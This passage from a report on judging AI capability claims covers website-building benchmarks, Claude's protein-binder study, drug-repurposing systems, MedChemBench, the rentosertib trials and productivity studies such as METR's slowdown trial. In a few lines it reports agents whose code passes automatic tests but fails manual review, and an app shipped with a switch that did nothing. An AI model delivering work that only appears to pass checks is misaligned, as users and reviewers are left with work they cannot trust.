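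Each expert saw two sites for the same brief, without the tools' names and in random left-right order, and had to view both in full. Order can influence votes. Arena found that voters favoured the left-hand model in battles it had inserted into ordinary chats, and it now corrects for this in several of its other arenas. The experts answered one question, with no option to choose a tie: "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?" This wording was meant to draw on professional standards more than personal taste.

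Jung and colleagues converted 4,075 votes into ratings with TrueSkill, a relative of the Bradley-Terry model that also tracks the uncertainty of each rating. A tool called Orchids came first, with 30.1 points and 67.5% of its votes. Figma Make had 27.5 points and 57.1%, and Replit came last with 21.0 points and 38.9%. Jung and colleagues describe Orchids as substantially ahead, but its 95% interval, from 26.6 to 33.6, overlaps with those of seven of the other nine tools. Each pair of sites received only about three votes on average, since there were 30 briefs and 45 possible pairs of tools for each.

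Several of the tools probably used the same underlying models. If so, much of the difference between the tools came from their harnesses, including their templates and image libraries, and the ranking is weak evidence about the models. Jung and colleagues also shortened the briefs for Figma Make, which accepted at most 500 characters. This may have hurt the tool by removing information or helped it by removing requirements.

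The experiment also can't show how reliable the tools are. Each tool got up to two attempts at each brief, with up to two repairs per attempt if the page failed to display. Jung and colleagues kept the first usable result. This was fair for comparing designs, since a blank page has no design to judge, but it excluded failures that a customer would encounter.

### Gemini against hired designers

Unlike *UI-Bench*, Google's study *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) included human-made pages. It compared the pages Gemini built with four alternatives: a page that a hired web developer made for the same prompt, the top Google search result, an ordinary formatted chatbot answer and plain text. The study used 92 real prompts from LMArena and 100 that the team wrote or selected, such as "how do I prepare my home for earthquakes". Two raters judged each pair and could choose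 either side or remain neutral.

On the LMArena prompts, raters preferred Gemini's page to the formatted answer 82.8% of the time, to the search result 90% of the time and to plain text 97% of the time. They preferred the hired developers' pages to Gemini's by 50.0% to 35.3%. Two raters judged each of the 92 prompts, so 92 judgements favoured the developers, 65 favoured Gemini and 27 were neutral. If the two were equally good and the judgements independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. On the other prompts, the developers won by a wider margin, 55.5% to 30.0%.

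The abstract describes the same result as Gemini being "at least comparable in 50% of cases". That is correct, but it counts every neutral verdict in Gemini's favour. If neutral verdicts are counted in the developers' favour instead, the developers were at least comparable in 65% of cases. The Bradley-Terry scores, 1800 for the developers' pages and 1736 for Gemini's, give a more balanced summary. A 64-point gap means the developers' pages would win about 59% of votes.

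The developers in this comparison were 18 well-reviewed freelancers hired by Google. Google paid them $100 to $130 a page, let them use AI tools and declined to answer their questions. They spent three to five hours on each page. This is a realistic comparison for a small business with little money. A design agency would normally talk to the client first and spend longer, so the study does not show how Gemini compares with agency work.

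In *Generative UI from Gemini 3 Pro*, the usability expert Jakob Nielsen argues that the search result is the fairer human baseline, because nobody can commission a designer for every search query and people normally get an existing page. That makes sense for a search engine, which has to answer millions of different queries. But a business that wants one website can hire a designer, so the comparison with the freelancers is more relevant to it. Nielsen also notes that the tasks were fairly simple. He cites a result of 56% to 43% in favour of the human designers, from the version of the paper that Google released with Gemini 3. The later version has a similar margin but many more neutral verdicts.

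Google was testing its own model and made choices that favoured it. Gemini had search, image generation, long instructions and software that repaired common errors. Raters saw finished pages, so they did not have to wait the minute or two that each page could take to generate. These conditions are reasonable for finding out what the model can do, and the team discloses them. It also published the developers' pages, so others can compare newer models' pages with them.

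### How much judges disagree

All these results average over people with different tastes. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026) measured how much those tastes differ by having 20 people judge the same 600 pairs of generated phone screens. The judges' design experience ranged from one introductory university course to jobs that involved design.

Two participants agreed on the better screen 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.25. Agreement would be about the same if 15 of the 20 people preferred one screen and five the other in every pair. Agreement varied by type of screen. It was 72% on forms, which have a clear purpose and a conventional layout, but only 54% to 57% on some others, including media players and login screens.

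Carelessness does not seem to explain this. Thirteen of the participants later reviewed the 106 most divisive pairs and wrote their reasons, and they kept 92.7% of their original choices. They could see those choices, which probably encouraged them to keep them, but their reasons were also fairly consistent across prompts. Some people wanted readable screens and others polished ones, and some preferred a simple interface and others a complete one.

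When raters disagree this much, two or three of them are too few to judge reliably which of two sites is better. Averages over hundreds of votes are much steadier, but they can hide why a model won. A model could win 64% of votes because everyone slightly prefers its sites, or because 64% of people always prefer them and the rest never do. In the second case, many users would be better served by the model that lost.

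A personal vibe test is therefore more useful for choosing a model than for ranking models in general. Peng and colleagues built a system that estimates a new user's taste from eight comparisons by finding earlier participants who made similar choices. Twelve new users preferred the screens it picked for them to screens based on general design guidelines and to screens based on their own written descriptions of what they liked.

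### What a vote does not reveal

People agree more easily on whether a function works than on matters of taste. Jung and colleagues cite an automated test called FrontendBench, whose results on specific interface behaviours matched experts' judgements about 90% of the time. But voters may not try every function. The agent that published an iPhone app left in a sound switch that did nothing, and voters who judge a website mainly by its looks could miss a button with the same fault. Jung and colleagues deliberately left load time, accessibility and code quality out of *UI-Bench*.

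*WebCoderBench* tests websites more broadly. Liu and colleagues started with a week of real requests to a company's AI service and kept 1,572. For each request, they wrote a checklist of what the site had to contain. A timer, for example, had to let the user set, start, pause and reset it, and play a sound at the end. They then scored every site on 24 metrics in nine groups. Programs measured some, such as errors while the page runs, and language models judged others, such as whether the site met its checklist.

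To combine the metrics, Liu and colleagues expressed each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average, then weighted it by importance, based on a survey of the company's staff. Of 899 replies, they kept the 141 that had taken longer than two minutes, and only two of those came from designers. The staff gave 13.8% of the weight to doing what the user asked and 9.0% to visual quality.

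No model was best at everything. The table shows the ranks of three of the 14 systems.

| Model | Visual quality | Accessibility | Maintainability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 4th | 14th | 7th | 1st |
| GLM-4.5 | 1st | 7th | 8th | 2nd |
| GPT-5-Codex (high effort) | 2nd | 1st | 14th | 9th |

GPT-5-Codex most clearly shows the risk of judging websites by their looks. Its sites were among the best-looking and the most accessible, but their code was by far the hardest to maintain. GPT-5, the best system overall, came last for accessibility, which here includes working on phones and in different browsers as well as for disabled users. These models are now well over a year old, so their ranks matter less than the finding that a system could do well on one quality and badly on another.

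Some of the measurements are crude. Maintainability, for example, is measured only by how much of the code is redundant and how many comments it contains, but a well-commented program can still be very hard to change. A better test would be to have a developer or another model add a feature six months later, and record how long it took.

GPT-5's first place also depends heavily on scores from a version of GPT-5, which judged how well each site matched the user's request. GPT-5 got the highest marks in all three categories that measured this. Without them, it would fall to fourth and GLM-4.5 would lead easily. But GPT-5 may simply be good at following requests, and dropping the categories would ignore what users most wanted. Liu and colleagues used different judges for different metrics to limit this kind of bias, but having a judge from another company mark the same categories would show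 whether bias had affected the result.

None of these studies tests security. Security matters less for a page that only displays information, which is mostly what *WebCoderBench* and *Generative UI* tested. But since July 2026, Arena has also ranked models on complete applications, and its example is a shop whose customers must log in to browse and buy. A voter can confirm that the login works but is unlikely to notice if a customer can read other people's orders by changing a number in the page's address. To find such flaws, testers would have to attack each site using a fixed list of common weaknesses and count how many sites have each one.

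### The evidence each claim needs

One saved example is enough to show that a model can build a working website, provided it includes the prompt, the code and a record of any human help. Somebody also has to use the site as a customer would, on both a phone and a computer. Models have long met this standard for simple sites. A shop that handles payments also has to withstand an attempt to break into it.

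A reliability claim needs a fixed set of briefs, a definition of success and a count of every attempt, including those that produce blank pages. If 90 of 100 sites for small businesses succeed, the true rate for similar briefs is probably between 83% and 94%. The rate may be different for other kinds of brief. In Google's study, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash produced errors on 29% of the LMArena prompts but on none of the team's own 100. Gemini 3 had no errors on the 192 prompts in the two sets combined, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.6%. A page without errors may still be useless to the person who asked for it, so the share of pages without errors is an upper limit on the model's success rate.

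In a comparison, both sides should work from the same brief, and the judges should not know who made which site. About 400 votes are enough to distinguish a 55% preference from an even split, but they should cover many sites, because repeated votes on a few sites mostly measure preferences among those particular sites. The judges should also resemble the people who will use the site. If the claim is that a model beats professional designers, the designers should receive a normal fee and be able to ask the client questions.

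None of these studies tests a benefit claim. Google's freelancers needed three to five hours for a page that Gemini could produce in a minute or two, but that measures only the time to a first version. The bakery owner also has to check the site, correct it and keep it up to date, and she might otherwise have used a template. A proper test would assign some businesses at random to build their sites with the model and others to build them however they normally would, then compare the owners' hours, the costs and the orders over several months.

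## Testing drug discovery claims in the laboratory and the clinic

A designed drug takes far longer to judge than a website because it takes years of work to get from a first good laboratory result to a medicine. Most claims about AI and drug discovery rest on one of the early tests, and how strongly they are supported depends on which test was used.

### From a computer score to a medicine

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body, called the target, and blocking it, activating it or delivering something to it. A designer chooses a target and a patch of its surface, and software proposes molecules that might fit there. Other software predicts how each molecule would attach to the target and gives the prediction a confidence score.

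A laboratory then makes the best-scoring molecules and measures whether they bind to the target. A common method is surface plasmon resonance, in which the laboratory fixes either the molecule or the target to a sensor, washes the other over it, and records how much sticks and how quickly it comes off. These measurements give the dissociation constant, K_D, which is the concentration at which the molecule occupies half of the target's binding sites. At a concentration C, the molecule occupies a share C / (C + K_D) of the sites. At 10 nanomolar (nM), for example, a molecule with a K_D of 10 nM occupies half the sites, and one with a K_D of 1,000 nM occupies about 1%. A lower K_D means tighter binding, which generally allows a lower dose.

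| Step | What a success supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Computer score | The design is worth making | Whether it binds at all |
| Binding | The molecule attaches to the purified target | Whether this changes what the target does, and what else the molecule attaches to |
| Function and selectivity | The molecule changes the target's activity and spares the other proteins tested | Whether it reaches the target in a living body |
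| Cells and animals | It has the intended effect in a model of the disease, at a tolerable dose | Whether the model resembles the human disease |
| Human trials | It is safe enough and, in a large trial, helps patients more than the alternative | Rare side effects and effects in other kinds of patient |

Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved, although all of them did well enough at the earlier steps. A good binding result, which comes long before those trials, therefore doesn't show that a molecule will become a drug.

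### Anthropic's binder study

In August 2026 Anthropic published laboratory results for proteins that Claude had designed. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview on designing minibinders, which are small proteins made to attach to a chosen target. The study measured binding, so it does not confirm Anthropic's June claim of a tenfold speed-up, which was about time saved with a different model, Mythos 5.

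Claude received little more than the names of 16 targets and some basic biological facts about them. For each target, it read the literature, chose a binding site, installed and ran open-source design programs, refined the results on the computer and returned 30 ranked designs. A model worked either on 14 targets at once for 48 hours with $50,000 of computing, or on a single target for 24 hours with $10,000.

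Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and measured the proteins. Anthropic shuffled the sequences and did not tell the laboratories which model had produced each design or how Claude had ranked it. Neither laboratory saw the other's data. Adaptyv made the proteins without living cells and fixed each design to the sensor, while Twist made them in human cells, with each design joined to part of an antibody.

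One target, a form of the muscle protein GDF-8, clumped together and gave no usable measurements. For the other 15 targets, 354 of 1,320 designs bound, and Claude had at least one binder for 14 of those targets.

| Campaign | Measurable targets | Designs | Binders | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, many targets at once | 13 | 390 | 88 | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, many targets at once | 13 | 390 | 104 | 26.7% |
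| Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 15 | 450 | 158 | 35.1% |
| Opus 4.8, one target at a time | 2 | 90 | 4 | 4.4% |
| All | 15 | 1,320 | 354 | 26.8% |

Unlike the launch demonstrations, these figures include the failures. The laboratories made the designs exactly as Claude delivered them, except that Anthropic later ordered 30 more designs for the inflammation protein TNFα from Claude's pool, using its own rule to choose them. Two of those 30 bound, so excluding all 30 would slightly raise the overall rate.

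The two laboratories' raw results agreed on 89% of the designs that both measured. Anthropic wrote the rule for settling disagreements after both laboratories had reported. This is a weakness, but it hardly matters here because Adaptyv's results alone would have given 336 binders, or 25.5%.

Success varied far more between targets than between models. Of 90 designs for TREM2, a receptor on immune cells, 72 bound, while none of the 90 for maltose-binding protein, a bacterial protein with a smooth surface, did. Designs for the same target tend to succeed or fail together, so the sample for predicting how Claude would do on a new target is the 15 targets, not the 1,320 designs. Those targets were not a random sample, because most are well studied. Claude succeeded on 14 of them, which would put the true success rate between 68% and nearly 100% if they had been random. Shanehsazzadeh also calls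 two of the 14 successes marginal, including one that rests on a single binder among 30 designs.

The computer scores did little to predict which targets would fail. They did help identify binders among designs for the same target, and 49% of Claude's top-ranked designs bound. But the three targets with the worst results had median scores of 0.68 to 0.70, compared with 0.72 for two targets on which Claude did well. Judged by the scores alone, Claude would have appeared to succeed on maltose-binding protein, which was one of the failures.

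The TNFα results show why the study is weak evidence for comparing the models. Opus 4.8 produced 12 binders from 90 designs, while Mythos Preview, the generally more capable model, produced none from 60. However, the 12 binders came from only four underlying protein shapes, and eight were variants of one shape. Each campaign ran once, so one lucky shape could account for most of the difference.

Nobody tested whether any of the 354 binders changes what its target does, or determined the structure of any binder attached to its target. Evidence of selectivity is also thin. Five of Twist's test plates included one unrelated protein to catch designs that stick to everything. However, 130 of the 233 binders tested on the mouse version of their target also bound it, which drug developers need for animal tests.

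### The comparison with open competitions

Adaptyv had previously run open competitions or hackathons on six of the targets, which provide a baseline from the same laboratory. The clearest comparison is for RBX1, part of the machinery that marks proteins for destruction. In the competition, 9 of 245 designs of the relevant kind (4%) bound to it. Of Claude's 90 designs, 28 (31%) bound, or 23 (26%) when judged only by Adaptyv's measurements, as the competitors' designs were.

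Anthropic included a good control for binding tightness. Because K_D measurements drift between experiments, it had the winning competition entry remade and measured on the same plate as Claude's designs. The winner's K_D was 45 nM, compared with 26 nM in the competition. Mythos Preview's top-ranked design was 3.9 nM, or 7.0 nM when pooled with other measurements, including Twist's. Even the pooled figure is about six times tighter than the winner, a difference well beyond the drift. Opus 4.8's top-ranked design, at 30 nM, was too close to the winner to tell which binds more tightly.

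The comparison between Claude and the competition's entrants was still unequal. The entrants included non-experts and worked under different limits on the number and type of designs. Claude came later, and its reading list included reports or results from four of the six competitions, including RBX1. Its designs were not copies, since 98% of those tested had no close relative in the main public database of protein structures, but unlike the entrants, it could learn from what had worked. Entering Claude in a live competition would remove that advantage.

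Adaptyv writes that Claude beat the hit rates from all of the company's competitions. Shanehsazzadeh analyzed the results more cautiously and found a clear advantage on four of the six targets. On EGFR, a receptor involved in cancer, 10 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 20 of 284 in the competition, a difference that could easily be chance. On the enzyme 15-PGDH, Adaptyv reports that Claude's success rate was more than three times higher, but Claude had one binder among 30 designs and the competition had one among 106. Adaptyv sells laboratory testing to people who design proteins with AI, so it has a commercial reason to be enthusiastic about the results.

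TREM2 also allowed a more demanding comparison, because another automated workflow, built around a single design program, had already produced nine binders from ten designs. The ten top-ranked designs from each of Claude's three TREM2 campaigns yielded ten, nine and ten binders. On this target at least, Claude matched a good existing pipeline but did not clearly improve on it.

### What "autonomous" means here

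Every Claude agent in the study started with instructions of about 16,000 words. Roughly a third of the text is scientific guidance, which lists suitable programs, requires designs from at least seven of them, explains how to choose a binding site and gives a formula for ranking candidates. Anthropic had tested that formula on 3,532 published designs, where it separated binders from non-binders better than earlier scores did. The rest of the text covers practical matters such as pacing the budget, supervising helper agents and checking results. Anthropic revised this part over several trial campaigns until Claude could reliably work for a day or two without stalling.

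The study was autonomous in that nobody made design decisions for individual targets, but people chose the targets, wrote the procedure, approved access requests and restarted crashed sessions. The result therefore supports the claim that Claude can carry out an expert's written procedure on many targets. It does not show that Claude would have come up with the procedure, or how much of the hit rate was due to Claude.

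The last gap matters most because Claude's final ranking closely followed the formula and predicted binding only about as well as the formula did. A fixed script that ran the same programs and sorted the results by the same formula might have found many of the same binders. Claude also did things a simple script could not, such as reading about each target and repairing software that failed, but the study can't show how much this helped. To find out, Anthropic could run the script, Claude with a one-page prompt, and human experts with the full procedure, all on the same targets and budget. Shanehsazzadeh says there was no matched human campaign and does not claim that Claude's designs are better than an expert's.

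Saving labour may be the larger benefit. Adaptyv suggests that any curious person could now run a whole campaign for a couple of thousand dollars, though Anthropic's single-target campaigns had budgets of five times that for computing alone.

### The usual hit rate, and the missing target

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) compares Claude's results with hit rates of 10–15%, which it describes as typical today. According to a footnote, this range is the overall hit rate for newly designed binders in Proteinbase, a public database. Many groups produced those designs at different times and for a different mix of targets.

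Hit rates range from zero to 80% across targets, so the overall rate depends heavily on which targets are included. Without its three best targets, Claude's overall rate falls from 26.8% to 17.0%, which is not far above the typical range.

The six competition targets allow a fairer comparison. Claude submitted 450 designs for them. If each had bound at the rate competitors achieved on the same target, about 57 (12.7%) would have succeeded. Adaptyv measured binding in 131 (29.1%), a bit more than double the competitors' rate. Other differences between Claude and the competitors remain, including the later start and the larger computing budget.

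Leaving out the target that clumped makes little difference. Counting all 120 of Claude's designs for it as failures would lower the hit rate from 26.8% to 24.6% and the score by target from 14 of 15 to 14 of 16. The exclusion was also reasonable, because tests on a target that sticks to the sensor by itself cannot show whether a design binds, and some of the 120 designs may be successes.

### The newer model's result

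In September 2026, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported results, again obtained with outside laboratories, for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The model's hit rate was nearly 50% across 12 targets. On three of them, its designs bound ten times more tightly than the best competition designs.

A footnote narrows the second claim. For one of the three targets, a protein on the surface of the Nipah virus, Anthropic compared Claude's binder only with designs aimed at the same part of the protein, the head. The best of those had a K_D of about 8 to 12 nM. A competitor's design for another part, the stalk, reached about 1.4 nM, which is comparable to Claude's best, according to the footnote. Comparing only head binders is defensible because they are better placed to stop the virus attaching to cells, but a reader of the main text would assume that Claude had beaten every entry tenfold.

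The higher hit rate is hard to interpret without the number of designs and the full list of targets, and the text of the announcement names only three targets. The choice of targets could explain a good part of the improvement. In the August study, Mythos Preview's hit rate was 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time. Excluding maltose-binding protein, TNFα and an artificial protein called BBF-14 raises that rate to 43.6% across the other 12 targets.

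### Latent-Y and a 56-fold speed-up

Latent Labs had an agent's designs tested in a laboratory before Anthropic did. *Latent-Y* (Schmon, Pretorius and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent, which combines a general-purpose language model with the company's own design model. It designs nanobodies, small antibody fragments that are closer than minibinders to the kinds of protein drug already in use. The company reports binders for six of nine targets, with between 1% and 28% of the designs binding on each successful target. The tightest binder had a K_D of 5.4 nM.

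The nine targets include the human and monkey versions of one protein, TNFL9, and both are among the six successes, so there were successes on five of eight distinct proteins. In the TNFL9 campaign, an expert corrected the agent when it began to aim at a site that was reachable in its cropped computer model but implausible in the real protein. The agent succeeded in four of the seven campaigns it ran alone, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 18% to 90%.

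These hit rates can't be compared with Claude's because nanobodies are a different kind of molecule, most of the targets were different, and Latent Labs identified hits by testing at a single concentration, while Anthropic's laboratories used five or six.

The abstract also states that experts working with Latent-Y completed campaigns 56 times faster than independent estimates. Schmon and colleagues got those estimates by interviewing ten experienced protein designers about each stage of the work separately, because people tend to underestimate a large job when they consider it as a whole. The estimates averaged about two weeks for a whole campaign, compared with five hours with the agent.

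The comparison does not come from doing the same job both ways. The designers estimated how long a typical campaign takes them, while the five-hour figure is the average of five runs that the agent completed by itself. Two of those runs were on targets for which the laboratory found no binder, so the figure measures the time to finish a list of designs, not the time to produce a working one.

The units also inflate the ratio. Five hours times 56 is 280 hours, which is close to two weeks counted day and night, but two working weeks contain only about 80 hours. The designers' estimates also included time spent waiting for computers, when a person can do something else. Randomised trials can measure both elapsed time and the hours people work, including time spent checking what the agent did. Elapsed time matters to anyone who wants the designs sooner, but a company needs the hours worked to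 know how much labour it saves.

### New uses for old drugs

Finding a new use for an existing drug avoids several early steps of drug development, because doctors already know much about its safety. It also suits language models, which can connect facts from thousands of papers. Researchers tried this with two systems announced in 2025.

Google's AI co-scientist is a group of Gemini agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. In *Towards an AI co-scientist*, Gottweis and colleagues (2025) report that it suggested drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Experts selected candidates from its list, and several of these drugs stopped leukaemia cells from growing in the laboratory at doses patients could plausibly receive. One was binimetinib, a drug for melanoma.

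Robin, an AI system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, looked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness (Ghareeb et al., *Robin*, 2025). It proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and listed drugs that might do this. People ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the data and suggested a second round. The best candidate, ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma, increased the cells' uptake of debris.

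Both results belong to the "cells" part of the fourth step. They show that the drugs affect cells in a dish, but many drugs do. Suppose a system names five drugs and three of them work. If 20% of similar drugs would have passed the same test, three or more successes would arise by chance about 6% of the time. If 40% would have passed, it would happen 32% of the time. The test therefore needs a comparison group, such as drugs chosen by a specialist or at random from the same class. A test of a cancer drug also needs to include healthy cells, to check that the drug doesn't kill them as readily as cancer cells.

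Whether the ideas were new depends on how narrowly one defines them. FutureHouse said that nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration, but researchers had already studied ROCK inhibitors, the class of drugs that includes ripasudil, in connection with macular degeneration. The pairing of drug and disease could be new even though the reasoning behind it was mostly familiar.

The co-scientist drew similar criticism. It had also suggested drugs for liver fibrosis, and a specialist told *New Scientist* that their effect on fibrosis was already well established. In another test, the system reached the same hypothesis about how bacteria share genes as a London team that had not yet published it. But an earlier paper by the team contained a key part of the answer. José Penadés, who led the work, said that the pieces had all been published separately and that the system had put them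 together.

Putting the pieces together is a real contribution, and a treatment that works helps patients even if someone else suggested it first. But whether the idea is new matters for judging the model, because finding a forgotten suggestion is a different skill from producing a new one, as GPT-5's Erdős "solutions" showed. To check, people who know the field should search the literature, patents and trial registers for the exact pairing, then for the drug's class and the mechanism. The system's makers should also publish its full list of suggestions, with a date, so that others can see how many were already known and how many later succeeded. A stronger test would be to see whether a model trained before the relevant discovery makes the same prediction.

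A hypothesis drawn from the literature is also only as reliable as the papers behind it. BioSpace's opinion article *AI will only revolutionize drug discovery and development* argues that irreproducible results are common and hard to detect, so models learn from them as well as from sound ones. If a suggestion depends on two or three published findings, repeating those experiments first may be the cheapest way to test it.

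### Questions from published research

Laboratory tests take weeks, so developers would like a test that a model can finish in an afternoon. OpenAI released one, MedChemBench, in November 2026. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* describes its 99 problems, which are based on 117 papers and patents in medicinal chemistry, the work of adjusting a molecule until it could serve as a drug. In most problems, the model gets the compounds and some of the results that researchers had at some point in a past project, and must say what happened next.

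One problem concerns drugs that block PRMT5, a protein studied in cancer research. The model has to predict how strongly three related compounds block it in cells, how easily they cross a cell barrier and how fast liver enzymes break them down. In the real experiments, one compound blocked PRMT5 at a lower dose, while another crossed the barrier more easily and broke down more slowly. Medicinal chemists often face such trade-offs, so this question is more realistic than one about a single property.

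GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2%. The total hides a large difference between skills. Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which scored 83.3% overall, got 95.4% for reconstructing molecules from drawings but only about half the credit for choosing compounds and predicting their properties. For the overall score to be 83.3%, the two harder skills can account for only about a quarter of the available credit. They are also the skills closest to deciding what to make next, so the overall score overstates the model's ability to design drugs.

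Part of the improvement from one model to the next is in reading chemistry correctly. In one task, the answer was a molecule with a ring of 18 atoms. GPT-6 Astra built it correctly in all ten answers, while GPT-5.6 Sol produced a ring of 15 atoms. A model needs this skill because it cannot reason about a molecule it has misread, but reading molecules correctly is not the same as having good judgement about drugs.

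OpenAI cannot rule out that its models saw the source papers in training. Published projects are also an unrepresentative sample, since companies and journals mostly report compounds that produced useful results. A model could do well by learning what successful projects tend to look like and still be poor at recognising one that is likely to fail. OpenAI accepts that the test does not show whether models can discover drugs or improve laboratory decisions. However, the score may understate the models' ability, because each answer was a single attempt without tools.

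Testing models on unpublished results would keep them from answering from memory. In July 2026 the drug company Insilico Medicine (2026) launched a set of benchmarks that draws partly on its own private data and past projects. But outsiders cannot inspect private questions, and Insilico both develops AI for drug discovery and offers the scoring as a service. A neutral body could collect models' predictions about experiments that laboratories have planned but not yet run, and score the predictions when the results arrive.

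### Rentosertib and the evidence from patients

The most advanced evidence in humans concerns rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. According to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), one of the company's AI systems identified the target, a protein called TNIK, and another generated the molecule. These are specialist tools, and the project began years before the frontier models of 2026, so the drug's success or failure is weak evidence of what Claude or GPT can do.

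The drug has completed a phase 2a trial, an early test in patients, mainly for safety and first signs of an effect. The trial enrolled 71 patients in China, and its main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a full breath. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that after 12 weeks, patients who took 60 mg once a day had gained 98.4 ml on average, while those on placebo had lost 20.3 ml.

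A gain is striking in a disease that normally only gets worse, but the trial compared three dosing schedules with placebo and had only 17 or 18 patients in each group. The report in *Nature Medicine* gives 95% confidence intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the 60 mg group and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for placebo. The difference between the two groups is therefore about 119 ml, with an interval of roughly −10 to 250 ml, which just includes no effect. The 60 mg dose also had the best result of the three, and the best result among several small groups tends to overstate the true effect. The trial justified running a larger one but did not establish that the drug works.

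On 9 September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in that larger trial, which the company describes as the world's first phase 3 trial of a drug created with generative AI. The company aims to give 320 patients either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks, without patients or doctors knowing which, and to compare how fast their lung capacity declines. The trial's lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 if all goes well.

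No AI-discovered drug had won approval from the US Food and Drug Administration when Singh (2026) reviewed the field in February in *AI in drug discovery*. Singh thought AI can speed up early discovery but has not yet solved the problem of drugs failing in the clinic. Rentosertib fits that description so far. It went from a chosen target to a candidate ready for preclinical testing in 18 months, compared with the three to four years that Singh gives as the traditional time, but nobody yet knows whether it will help patients.

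If it does, that will show that AI tools can contribute to a working medicine, but finding out whether their drugs succeed more often than others requires counting successes across many drugs. Suppose one in ten ordinary drugs that enter human trials wins approval, and AI doubles that to one in five. Researchers would need to follow about 200 drugs of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Insilico, which has worked on AI drug discovery longer than most companies, says it has nominated 31 candidates in six years.

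## Testing claims that a model speeds up work

It may take decades to learn whether AI leads to more successful drugs, but researchers can find out in weeks whether a model saves drug designers time. A claim like "ten times faster" compares how long work takes with the model to how long comparable people take to do the same kind of work, to the same standard, without it. The company making the claim has often measured only the time with the model. Anthropic did not publish the time without the model for its tenfold claim about drug design, and Latent Labs relied on designers' estimates for its 56-fold claim.

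Evaluators may guess how long a task takes without AI to avoid paying for the same work twice, but a wrong guess can inflate the measured speed-up. The choice of tasks can inflate it too. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that found a 56% speed-up from AI. The programmers in that experiment wrote a very basic web server, a task that is unlike most software work and probably resembles a lot of the AI's training data. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a more realistic task and estimated that AI reduced the time taken by about 21%, with a wide margin of error.

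Timing only the first draft leaves out the time spent checking and repairing it. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran an agent on a few real software tasks and found that its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. More recent agents do better, but according to METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would still reject about half of the agents' test-passing solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems.

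### One fast step in a slow project

If a step takes up a share f of a project's time and a model makes it s times faster, the project takes 1 − f + f/s of its former time, provided the steps are done one after another. For example, if a step that took 20% of the time becomes ten times faster, the project takes 0.80 + 0.02 = 0.82 of its former time, a saving of 18%. Even if the step took no time, the saving would be only 20%. To make the whole project ten times faster, the model would have to speed up steps that account for at least 90% of its original time.

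A model might cut one step of a 100-day project from 20 days to two. If people then need five days to check and repair the result, the project takes 87 days, and the step is less than three times faster once that work is counted. If the step used to run alongside a 30-day wait for laboratory materials, speeding it up may not shorten the project.

Bottlenecks also make it hard to infer productivity from output. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents alone have nevertheless more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of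 his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

One reader of Kwa's note considered the strictest case, in which coding used to take half of a researcher's time and every result needs a fixed amount of code. If coding became instant, the researcher could produce twice as many results, which would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code suggests either that coding used to take nearly all of the researchers' time or, more plausibly, that they now write more code for each result.

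### The trial that found a slowdown

Becker and colleagues at METR avoided most of these errors in a randomised trial published in July 2025. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

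The trial covered 246 jobs, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, the developers could use any AI tool or none, and mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Fixing the list of jobs before the coin flip kept them from steering suitable jobs towards AI. The recorded times included making changes that other developers asked for in review, so rushing out a careless draft saved little time.

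| Estimate of how AI changed completion time | Change |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' impression afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The times that the developers recorded showed that AI had slowed them down, yet they believed it had made them faster. Estimating the time saved is harder than remembering how long a job took, because it requires imagining the same job done without AI. The trial is therefore strong evidence against relying on impressions of speed, even though the tools it tested are long out of date.

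The size of the slowdown is less certain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before, and people who know a project very well may gain less from AI. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence that five contributed. They said that the result did not show AI to be useless in other settings, and that later models might well speed up the same developers.

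### Developers who would not work without AI

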